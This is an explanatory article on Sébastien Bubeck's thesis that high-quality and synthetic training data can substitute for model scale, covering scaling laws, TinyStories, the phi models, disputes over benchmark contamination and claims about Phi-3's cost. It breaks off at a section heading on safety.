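# Sébastien Bubeck on synthetic data and data quality as a substitute for scale

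## Before the first phi model: scaling laws, scarce text and Bubeck's question

Sébastien Bubeck, a machine-learning researcher, has argued since 2023 that well-chosen training text can substitute for much of a language model's size. At Microsoft, before moving to OpenAI, he led the work on phi, a series of small language models trained largely on filtered web pages and text generated by larger models. When that work began, most developers expected better models to come from bigger networks and more text, and they had numbers to support this.

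### Pretraining and the scaling laws

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjust the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of that token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. After training, the model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

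Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave a simple estimate of the computation needed for pretraining in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To make one prediction, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × parameters × tokens in total. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which required about 3 × 10^23 operations.

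Kaplan and colleagues then trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded how the loss fell. Loss measures error in pretraining, and it is higher the less probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. Each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that text was plentiful. The exponent they fitted for the amount of text implies a factor of about 0.94 per doubling. A scaling law predicts that loss will fall by a fixed proportion each time a developer multiplies the inputs by a fixed factor. Each doubling costs twice as much as the last and lowers the loss by slightly less, but a laboratory can forecast the gain before paying for it.

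Researchers also had to decide how to divide computation between parameters and tokens, and the first answer was wrong. Kaplan's group advised using a tenfold increase in computation mostly for size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested the prediction with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it across a large range of tests. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb, so anyone who wanted to double a model's size efficiently had to find twice as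 much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in a formula that bears directly on Bubeck's later argument:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because natural text is never fully predictable. The second term, the penalty for a finite model, shrinks as N grows, and the third, the penalty for finite text, shrinks as D grows. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments. Because D is only a count, a token of spam counts the same as a token of a physics textbook. The formula reflects the kind of text only through its constants, and Kaplan's group had already linked their own values to the web dataset they used.

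### The data wall

If text must grow in step with models, developers could run short of new, useful human text. People in the field call this point the data wall, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and data, tried to estimate when developers would reach it. In the institute's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected models to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. This forecast was current when Bubeck's team began its work.

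In the institute's June 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The full paper, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) rewrote for the revision, gives the arithmetic. They multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by the average amount of plain text on a page and got about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that between 10 and 40 percent of web text, once duplicates are removed, is good enough to train on, then scaled the figure up because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that pace,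 they would reach 300 trillion in about four years.

Two findings had pushed back the date when text was expected to run out. Carefully filtered web text turned out to match or beat curated collections of books and papers as training data, which enlarged the stock of good text about fivefold. Training on the same text more than once added a further factor of two to five. Part of the delay therefore came from selecting existing text better, which is half of what Bubeck recommends. But many developers "overtrain" small models, giving them far more text than the 20-to-1 rule prescribes, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that with fivefold overtraining, the stock would last only until 2027.

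Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, told Fortune (2024) that developers who hit such a limit can no longer scale up their models efficiently, and that scaling had probably been the most important way of improving them. Epoch AI has since become less concerned, and in its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, it argues that generated text, images and video should make limits on the data supply surmountable.

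### Bubeck and GPT-4

Bubeck came to language models from mathematical theory. According to his Microsoft Research profile, he spent three years as an assistant professor at Princeton, joined Microsoft in 2014, and won several best-paper awards for work on online decision making, convex optimization and adversarial robustness. By early 2023 he was leading the Machine Learning Foundations group in Redmond, and his team had access to GPT-4 before its release. Their report on it, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", set off a wide debate about whether the phrase fit the model.

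In an episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* recorded in March 2023, Bubeck described the moment that had impressed him most. He had asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers, and it wrote code that drew a recognizable animal, although he was fairly sure that nobody had ever put such a drawing online. He also described failures, including GPT-4's inability to plan ahead in simple arithmetic puzzles.

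At that point, Bubeck attributed the model's intelligence to both the scale and the variety of its training data. The dataset OpenAI used was so large and diverse, he suggested, that intelligence was the only structure that could make sense of it, though he called this only a reasonable hypothesis. His evidence that variety mattered came from a small experiment on systems of linear equations. A network trained only on systems with three variables failed on systems with four. A second network, trained on the same equations and Wikipedia, could handle systems with four and five.

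GPT-4 was poorly suited to testing the hypothesis because Bubeck did not know exactly what was in its training data. He compared studying such a model to working out the phases of water by staring at a waterfall, and said physicists get further with small controlled experiments on pure water. In a 2024 interview with Turing Post, he recalled that after the "Sparks" paper his team decided it had to build its own model to understand what was happening inside such systems. They had never trained a large model. They had little data and only a couple of dozen graphics processors, and he said this shortage forced them to be selective about text.

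Bubeck put the aim of the project to the technology reporter Reed Albergotti as a question: "What were the minimum ingredients that were needed for this intelligence to emerge?" (*New synthetic data techniques could change the way AI models are trained*, November 2023). Scaling laws cannot answer this because they describe what happens when a developer adds more of everything, and finding the minimum requires taking things away.

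### TinyStories

Two of Bubeck's colleagues at Microsoft Research had already tried. According to Microsoft's *Tiny but mighty*, a 2024 company feature, Ronen Eldan was reading bedtime stories to his daughter when he began to wonder how much a model could learn from words that a four-year-old understands. At the time, models with around 125 million parameters could rarely produce more than a few coherent words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English itself was too hard for these models or whether the breadth of the web was overwhelming them. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store a huge number of facts while it is still learning how a sentence works.

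To separate the two, they needed text with the grammar and reasoning of ordinary English but very little of its subject matter, so they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories a few paragraphs long. Training text written by a model instead of a person, like these stories, is called synthetic data. A model that writes or grades another model's training text is called its teacher model, and training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation.

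The hard part was getting millions of different stories out of the teacher. A language model tends to produce probable continuations, so a plain request for a children's story yields the same few plots. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, did not fix this. Eldan and Li instead compiled a list of simple words, drew one verb, one noun and one adjective at random for each request, and told the teacher to use all three in the story. Often they also required a random feature or two, such as dialogue or a bad ending. One request called for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" with a bad ending, and GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down.

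The method works because the story's subject is no longer left to the teacher model. No stock plot contains both thunder and decorating, so the teacher has to construct one that does, and words it would seldom produce unprompted appear as often as any others on the list. The Microsoft feature says the list has 3,000 words, but the paper, which is the more direct source, gives about 1,500. Even the shorter list, if it divides evenly into three classes, yields 125 million triples with one word from each class. Eldan described the general problem to Turing Post with another example, saying that a model asked to list all commonsense facts will repeat the obvious ones and never reach the obscure ones.

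Eldan and Li trained tiny models on these stories, each in at most 30 hours on a single graphics processor. To test the models, they wrote about 50 story openings by hand, had each model complete every opening ten times, and asked GPT-4 to mark the results out of ten. For comparison, they gave the same openings to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model trained on web text.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
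|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on TinyStories | about 1 million | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Trained on TinyStories | under 10 million | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

The difference shows in the stories. In one opening, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. A 28-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories continued with Jane finding the soup bitter and Tom fetching her bread and cheese. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, continued with somebody shouting about liking soup "old and fresh".

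This is strong evidence that fluent English does not by itself require hundreds of millions of parameters. It is harder to interpret as evidence about data quality, because the stories are cleaner than web text but also cover far less of the world. The test also favored the small models, since GPT-2 had never specialized in children's stories, and the model that graded the completions was one of the two that had written the training text. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because Eldan and Li checked the completions for overlap with the training stories and found that the models were not copying them. Size still mattered for creativity, which kept improving in larger models but stayed well below GPT-4's, while grammar leveled off early. The small models also depended indirectly on large-scale training, because it had produced the models that wrote their training stories.

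### The strong and the weak form of the thesis

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first phi model, phi-1, concluded from TinyStories that better data can "dramatically change the shape of the scaling laws" and might let much leaner models match large ones. This is the strong form of the thesis that data quality can substitute for scale. Bubeck is one of the paper's nineteen authors, so the wording is the group's.

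A change in the shape of the scaling law would have to appear in the exponents of the Chinchilla formula. Loss would fall along a different curve as models grew, and having too few parameters would matter less than it does on web text. Showing this requires training models of several sizes on good text and the same sizes on ordinary text, then comparing them on a common test. TinyStories included only the models trained on good text, for which Eldan and Li reported scaling behavior similar to that of large models.

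The weak form is that a model trained on text selected for quality should beat one of the same size trained on ordinary text. A larger model can still stay ahead, particularly if its developers adopt the same methods. Bubeck has often taken this position in public. He told a Microsoft writer in 2024 that clear, textbook-like material makes the model's task "much easier", but that a gap remained between small models and the big ones in the cloud. He added that "maybe there will always be a gap", because the big models would keep improving too.

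## 2023: phi-1, phi-1.5 and the dispute over contaminated tests

In June 2023, Bubeck's team applied the TinyStories method to computer code. Their new model, phi-1, had the narrow task of writing short Python functions from English descriptions.

### The phi-1 recipe

Gunasekar and colleagues first looked through random samples of the code that other developers used to train language models. Many files made no sense without other files, and many did little more than set constants or configure a window. The interesting algorithms tended to be inside long, badly documented functions. The team guessed that a language model, like a student, would have trouble learning programming from such code. They wanted textbook-quality data, text that was clear, self-contained, instructive and balanced.

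They started with more than 35 billion tokens of Python from The Stack, a public collection of openly licensed code, and from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner. To grade the millions of remaining files, the team used an older code model to turn each file into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content, and trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4's grade from those numbers. About 6 billion tokens passed the filter.

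The team measured the effect of filtering on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems from OpenAI. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the model's code counts as correct only if it passes a set of automatic tests. A model with 350 million parameters trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.2 percent, even after about 200 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained on the filtered code reached 17.7 percent after about 75 billion. This is the paper's clearest evidence that filtering alone improves a model, because the better model was trained on less text.

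GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. The team varied the topic and intended reader to avoid the repetition that Eldan and Li had encountered when generating children's stories. Adding the textbooks raised the small model's score to 20.1 percent. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises with solutions, totaling about 180 million tokens, which the team varied by requiring different function names. Each exercise consists of a function's name, a description and the finished code, the same format as a HumanEval problem. Gunasekar and colleagues withheld some details of the generation process for proprietary reasons, so outsiders could not reproduce the data.

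The full phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters. After about eight passes through the filtered code and the textbooks, a little over 50 billion tokens in all, it scored 29 percent on HumanEval. Finetuning, a short further round of training on the exercises, raised its score to 50.6 percent. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, scored 33.6 percent, or 40.8 percent with a special prompt. phi-1 also scored slightly higher than its teacher model, GPT-3.5, which the paper lists at 47 percent. On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, phi-1 beat StarCoder by much less, 55.5 percent to 52.7. WizardCoder, a version of StarCoder with further training on machine-written instructions, beat phi-1 on HumanEval with 57.3 percent, which fits the weak form of the thesis.

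The exercises made up less than 3 percent of phi-1's data and accounted for more than 40 percent of its score. Gunasekar and colleagues argue that the exercises taught the model more than a format. After finetuning on them, phi-1 also wrote better programs with Pygame and Tkinter, code libraries for games and graphical interfaces that the exercises never used. The team suggests that the exercises helped the model organize what it had learned in pretraining, though the evidence is a handful of examples. Other examples show that the skill was brittle. phi-1 failed to write a four-layer neural network from a description, but tended to succeed when the team put the line "import torch" before the same request.

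### How much computation phi-1 saved

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough comparison with StarCoder:

- phi-1: 6 × 1.3 billion × 50 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10^20 operations
- StarCoder: 6 × 15.5 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 9.3 × 10^22 operations

StarCoder used roughly 240 times as much training compute as phi-1, because it was 12 times as large and processed 20 times as much text during training.

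This comparison leaves out the computation done by the teacher, GPT-3.5. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters, the figure in the phi-1 paper, then writing up to 1.2 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises took about 4 × 10^20 operations, as much as training phi-1 itself. With that included, StarCoder took about 120 times as much computation as phi-1. Training the teacher took far more than writing the text: GPT-3, from which GPT-3.5 descends, had needed about 3 × 10^23 operations, more than three times StarCoder's total. A company that already owns the teacher can reasonably ignore that training, but anyone who wants to know whether good text can replace large-scale training altogether has to count it.

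### phi-1.5 and the comparison with web text

A coding model is weak evidence about language in general, so the team next tried common-sense reasoning. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) described the result, phi-1.5, a few months later. The team kept phi-1's architecture and its 7 billion tokens of data, and added about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text in the style of textbooks, covering science, daily life and what other people think and feel. They chose 20,000 topics to seed this text and included samples of web pages in the prompts for variety. The only human-written part of the training set was phi-1's filtered code.

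Li and colleagues also trained the same architecture on filtered web text and code with no synthetic data, and a third model on a mixture of filtered and synthetic data. This comparison is closer to a controlled test of the thesis than TinyStories was. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model and, for reference, for Llama 2 7B, an openly released Meta model about five times as large.

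| Test | Filtered web only | phi-1.5, mostly synthetic | Mixture | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 43.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
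| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 45.3 |

Synthetic text made a large difference on the tests of reasoning. The gain on GSM8K is the most striking, although phi-1.5 achieved it by writing small programs to do the arithmetic. Synthetic text made no difference on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues think relies more on memorized knowledge. MMLU also draws heavily on knowledge, yet the score there rose by almost seven points. Still, phi-1.5 stayed well behind Llama 2 7B on both HellaSwag and MMLU, while beating it on the other four tests. Textbooks on 20,000 topics can teach a small model to work through a problem without supplying all the facts that a larger model learns from the web.

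phi-1.5 also had less training data than the web-only model, 30 billion tokens against 95 billion, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain its advantage. The difference in subject matter is more serious, because the team chose the topics for phi-1.5's data and asked for exercises with answers, while the web-only model was trained on whatever passed the filter. Either better writing or closer resemblance to the tests would produce the scores in the table.

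### The charge of contamination

Skeptics soon suggested that the high scores came from contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in the training data, which would let a small model score surprisingly well. Susan Zhang, a machine-learning researcher, posted examples of phi-1.5 completing GSM8K questions and argued that it had trained on the benchmark. Rylan Schaeffer wrote a satire, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, about a tiny model that gets perfect scores because its training data consists of the tests.

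Pratyush Maini, who ran his own evaluations of phi-1.5, made a more careful objection. The team had not explained how it chose its topics, and Maini thought the data might already contain questions and answers, with a very large share on the subjects of the benchmarks. Li and colleagues partly support this, since they tentatively credit phi-1.5's ability to follow instructions to the exercises and answers in their textbooks. Even if no test questions leaked, such practice would make phi-1.5 look stronger on the benchmarks, relative to models without it, than it would on unfamiliar tasks.

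Generated text makes leaked test questions harder to find. Developers usually search the training data for long strings of words that also occur in the test. A teacher model that has seen the test can reproduce a question in other words, and the search will miss it. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the questions of three benchmarks until a standard overlap check no longer detected them. After training on the reworded questions, Meta's Llama 2 13B rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM8K. Meta's CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0 to 81.1 percent on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0.

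These figures are an upper limit, because Yang and colleagues reworded whole tests and trained on little else, whereas accidental leaks are smaller. To look for such leaks, the group searched real training sets for the passages nearest in meaning to each test question and asked GPT-4 whether any was a rewording of it. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions written by an OpenAI model, they found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. They also found 26 in a small sample of the training data for StarCoder, the main model phi-1 was meant to beat. LMSYS, the research group behind the study, reports in a shorter account, *Catch me if you can!* (2023), that StarCoder's developers had already removed files containing HumanEval's descriptions or solutions.

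### The checks in the phi-1 paper

Gunasekar and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They searched for 13-word strings shared between HumanEval problems and the exercises, and the four problems that matched were all false positives. They considered this check too crude and added two others.

The phi-1 team asked colleagues who had seen neither the exercises nor the final model to write 50 new problems of a kind unlikely to appear in real code or in exercises. One asks for a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other entry, drops the small ones and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded the answers. phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51. The paper calls phi-1's score "significantly higher", but a difference of one percentage point on 50 problems cannot support that claim. It also reports the same ranking as on HumanEval, but the 350-million-parameter version of phi-1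 beat StarCoder by 45 to 34 on HumanEval and lost by 45 to 51 on the new problems.

Phi-1 lost its wide lead on the new problems, but a tie with a model twelve times as large is still a good result. The exercises had clearly helped, since phi-1 scored 37 percent on the same problems before finetuning.

For the other check, the team deleted every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem and retrained phi-1 on the rest. They judged resemblance by comparing embeddings and the grammatical structure of the code, with a threshold for how closely the structures had to match. They removed about 5 percent of the exercises at a threshold of 0.95 and 40 percent at 0.8, where even a vague likeness could be enough. With the 40 percent removed, phi-1's score fell from 50.6 to 45.1 percent. StarCoder, with its special prompt, scored 41.5 percent in the team's own run, so phi-1's lead over it shrank from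 15 problems to 6.

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, does not explain phi-1's performance, but their breakdown supports a narrower conclusion. The next table covers only the HumanEval problems that had no close match among the original exercises.

| Match threshold | Problems without a match | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder with special prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
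| 0.95 | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 0.90 | 71 | 33.8% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| 0.85 | 58 | 29.3% | 34.5% | 31.0% |
| 0.80 | 48 | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |

On problems without a close match among the exercises, the original phi-1 had no real lead over StarCoder at any threshold. The gaps were one to three problems, in either direction. Its advantage came almost entirely from problems with a close match. At the 0.95 threshold, 71 of the 164 problems had one, and phi-1 solved 81.7 percent of them, compared with 57.7 percent for StarCoder.

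Memorization is only part of the reason. StarCoder never saw the exercises and also did twice as well on the matched problems, so they must be easier or more common types of task. Phi-1 still solved 74.6 percent of them when retrained without the closest matches, although exercises just under the similarity threshold stayed in the training data. Most plausibly, the 880,000 short exercises made phi-1 very good at writing the sort of function that makes up most of HumanEval. On other problems it was about as good as StarCoder, which is the more impressive finding for Bubeck's thesis because phi-1 was trained with much less computation.

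### Tests written after the fact

An outside group can write a new test instead of trying to find out what is in a training set. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, Scale AI, supplies training data. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, and people who worked through both sets under time pressure did slightly better on GSM1k. A model that had learned arithmetic without memorizing the test should therefore score about the same on both.

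Most phi models scored lower on the new problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the standard prompt and with an alternative that has different worked examples. Microsoft released Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, in December 2023, and Phi-3-mini followed in 2024.

| Model | GSM8K, standard | GSM1k, standard | GSM8K, alternative | GSM1k, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
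| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 32.1 | 27.1 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 51.8 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k version) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.6 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 27.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | 91.9 | 92.7 |

phi-1.5 lost five points under both prompts, about a sixth of its score. Phi-3-mini's loss nearly vanished with the alternative prompt, so some of the gap may come from familiarity with the standard examples, which Zhang and colleagues took from GSM8K's own training set. The skeptics were right that the published scores were too high. They were wrong if they meant that nothing lay behind them, because phi-1.5 did about as well on problems it could not have seen as Llama 2 13B, a model ten times its size.

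Microsoft had announced that Phi-2 outperformed Llama 2 70B, a model 25 times larger, on coding and mathematics. Under the standard prompt, Phi-2 led Llama 2 70B by 56.6 to 55.2 on GSM8K but trailed it by 50.4 to 54.4 on the new problems. In the same announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that public benchmarks might leak into training data. It pointed to the phi-1 checks and said that it had also tried Phi-2 on internal tests, which outsiders could not repeat.

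Leaked questions may not be the only cause of such drops. Zhang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of a model's drop and the probability it assigned to the wording of GSM8K's questions, which is a rough sign of having seen them. They suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose among versions of a model by benchmark score. GSM1k can detect only part of this, because it imitates GSM8K so closely that a model trained heavily on that style of problem would do well on both. It therefore doesn't resolve Maini's objection.

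The phi team eventually adopted fresh tests itself. For phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, again including Bubeck, improved the procedure for removing test questions from the training data (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). They also tested the model on the November 2024 AMC-10 and AMC-12, American high-school mathematics contests held after they had collected all their training data. They looked at the results only after fixing every setting of the final model. Averaged over 100 runs on four versions of the contest, phi-4 outscored other models of its size and much larger ones. The comparison left out models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. One of these, QwQ, averaged 124.5 points out of 150, but it has more than twice as many parameters as phi-4 and used four times as many tokens.

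*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on phi-4's successor, takes the same precaution. It includes results on a harder contest, AIME, using the 2025 edition, which appeared after the training data was final.

This is the best answer the team has given to the charge of contamination, since nobody can train on questions that do not yet exist. But it covers only one field, and phi-4 was trained intensively for that field, with tens of millions of human-written questions and answers among its sources. It also cannot show that the 2023 scores were valid, because phi-4 has more than ten times as many parameters as phi-1.5 and was built with a stricter process.

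## 2024: Phi-3 and the claims about cost and safety

Microsoft enlarged the phi series and began to sell it while outsiders disputed its test scores. According to Microsoft Research's *Phi-2*, the December 2023 model trained for 14 days on 96 graphics processors, using 1.4 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes. To give it a head start, the team transferred what phi-1.5 had learned into the larger network.

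In April 2024, Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. It answered 69 percent of MMLU's exam questions correctly, according to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). GPT-3.5 scored 71.4 percent, and Mixtral, an open model with 45 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, scored 70.5 percent. With each parameter stored in four bits, Phi-3-mini took up 1.8 gigabytes and ran offline on an iPhone 14 at more than 12 tokens per second.

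### Data matched to a model's size

Bubeck's explanation had changed a little since 2023. He told Quach (2024), in *Microsoft, Apple look to go big with smaller AI models*, that developers had barely begun to look for the right complexity of data for each size of model. He called the goal the "data optimal regime". A small model has few parameters, so each fact it memorizes takes up room that it could use for reasoning. For example, the Phi-3 team removed the result of one day's Premier League football match from Phi-3-mini's training data, though it may be worth keeping for a frontier model. They pretrained Phi-3-mini first mostly on web pages, for general knowledge and language, and then on more strictly filtered pages mixed with synthetic text, for logical reasoning and niche skills.

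The *Phi-3 Technical Report* uses the word "optimal" to describe an aim, and states in a footnote that the team had not found a provably best mixture. When the team trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the same data, some scores rose much less between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion. The team took this as a sign that the larger model needed a different mixture. If so, which text counts as high quality depends on the model's size, and developers have to redo part of the selection each time they change it.

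The team had also scaled up its own recipe, although Bubeck told Quach that the rest of the industry "seems to be mostly about scaling up". Phi-3-mini was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which is 110 times the 30 billion in phi-1.5's dataset, or 22 times the 150 billion that phi-1.5 processed over several passes. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training Phi-3-mini took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, 64 times as many as phi-1.5 and more than Meta's original Llama-7B. Phi-3-mini was trained on almost 870 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that the Chinchilla rule prescribes.

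The strong form of the thesis is that good data changes the shape of the scaling law. The Phi-3 team plotted MMLU error against model size for four phi models and the Llama 2 family. The phi models' error rate falls steeply, from 62 percent at 1.3 billion parameters to 24 percent at 7 billion. But the Llama 2 models all learned from the same data, while the larger phi models were trained on far more text than phi-1.5, and the team kept improving how it selected that text. The chart therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from better data and how much from more of it.

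### The tenfold saving

In April 2024 Bubeck told Reuters that Phi-3 was "dramatically cheaper" than other models with similar capabilities, with "a 10x cost difference".

The phi-1.5 report shows where such savings come from. Li and colleagues compared phi-1.5 with Llama-7B on the same type of processor:

| | phi-1.5 | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | 7 billion |
| Training time (processor hours) | 1,500 | over 80,000 |
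| Time to write one token | under 3 ms | 14 ms |
| Memory needed to run | 3.5 GB | 18 GB |

The two running costs differ by a factor of about five, and so do the parameter counts. Good data reduces running costs only by letting a small model replace a larger one, so Bubeck's figure depends on which larger model one considers equivalent. Phi-3-mini is a twelfth of the size of Mixtral, though Mixtral uses only some of its parameters for each token. Llama 3 8B, which Meta had just released, is about twice the size of Phi-3-mini and scored two points lower on MMLU, so a tenfold saving over Llama 3 8B is implausible.

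Prices in 2026 are consistent with this. Maxim AI's *phi 4 mini instruct*, a vendor's price tracker, lists Phi-3-mini's successor, Phi-4-mini, at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. The median chat model costs $0.50 and $1.44, about five to seven times as much, but this comparison doesn't account for differences in ability. A version of Amazon's Nova Lite costs $0.06 per million input tokens, slightly less than Phi-4-mini.

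None of these figures include the teacher model. Microsoft has not said what Phi-3's synthetic text cost, and Bubeck declined to tell Quach which model wrote it. The best available comparison is Cosmopedia, an open dataset that the AI platform Hugging Face built in imitation of phi-1.5's data. Basheer (2024) reports in *Hugging Face Releases World's Largest Open Synthetic Dataset* that Mixtral wrote its 25 billion tokens of textbooks, stories and articles. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, this took more than 10,000 hours on H100 processors. phi-1.5 needed about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text and trained for 1,500 hours on the slower A100, so generating that text may well have cost several times as much as training the model.

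The developer pays once to generate the synthetic text and can reuse it, while users save money every time they run the model. Bubeck's claim therefore applies much better to a company that makes millions of calls than to a laboratory that trains one model for light use. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, argues that the expense of generating text with large models limits the approach, and prefers to have small models rephrase existing web pages.

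Bubeck told Turing Post that it is worth spending more on a frontier model such as GPT-4 in healthcare, or when an assistant has to understand a whole software project. Small models suit jobs where speed and price matter and a few errors are tolerable, or where data must stay on the device. In the same weeks as the tenfold claim, he also said that small models may never catch up with large ones. The two statements are compatible, because a small model can be ten times cheaper at the tasks it does well and still be the wrong choice for the rest.

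### Stored facts, and tests against use

Microsoft acknowledged at the launch that Phi-3 models do worse on tests of factual knowledge because a smaller model has less capacity to retain facts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Phi-3-mini scored 64.0 percent, compared with 85.8 percent for GPT-3.5. The team's remedy was to supplement the model with a search engine. Asked about the 2026 Winter Olympics, Phi-3-mini gave a wrong answer without search results and a correct one with them.

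Size only partly explains the gaps in the Phi-3 models' factual knowledge. Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 73.9 on TriviaQA, while Mistral 7B scored 75.2 with half as many. Phi-3-small scored 58.1, below the smaller Phi-3-mini. The team removed information such as football results from the training data to make room for reasoning, so the missing facts are partly an expected result of that choice.

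Another complaint was that phi models did better on tests than in use. The Decoder's *Microsoft's small and efficient LLM Phi-3 beats Meta's Llama 3* (2024) cautioned at the launch that benchmark results and perceived performance need not match. Nestor Maslej, who edits Stanford University's AI Index Report, had told Semafor that the AI industry tests models on competition mathematics, which few companies need to solve.

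Microsoft's own figures for the next version, Phi-3.5, give the complaint some support. Arena Hard is closer to everyday use than an exam is, because it consists of difficult requests that users typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In Arena Hard, another model grades the replies.

| Model | MMLU | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 69.0 | 37.0 |
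| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 25.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.3 | 42.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (42 billion, 6.6 billion in use at a time) | 78.9 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.7 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.2 | 75.0 |

Phi-3.5-MoE beat GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but scored half as much on Arena Hard, which is built from users' requests. It scored ten points higher than Phi-3.5-mini on MMLU and less than one point higher on Arena Hard. Contamination of the training data with test questions could produce such a gap, but so could weaker training in conversation. Phi-3.5-mini beat the larger Llama 3.1 8B on both tests, so the complaint that phi models do better on exams than on users' requests does not apply equally to all of them.

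### Does textbook data make a model safer?

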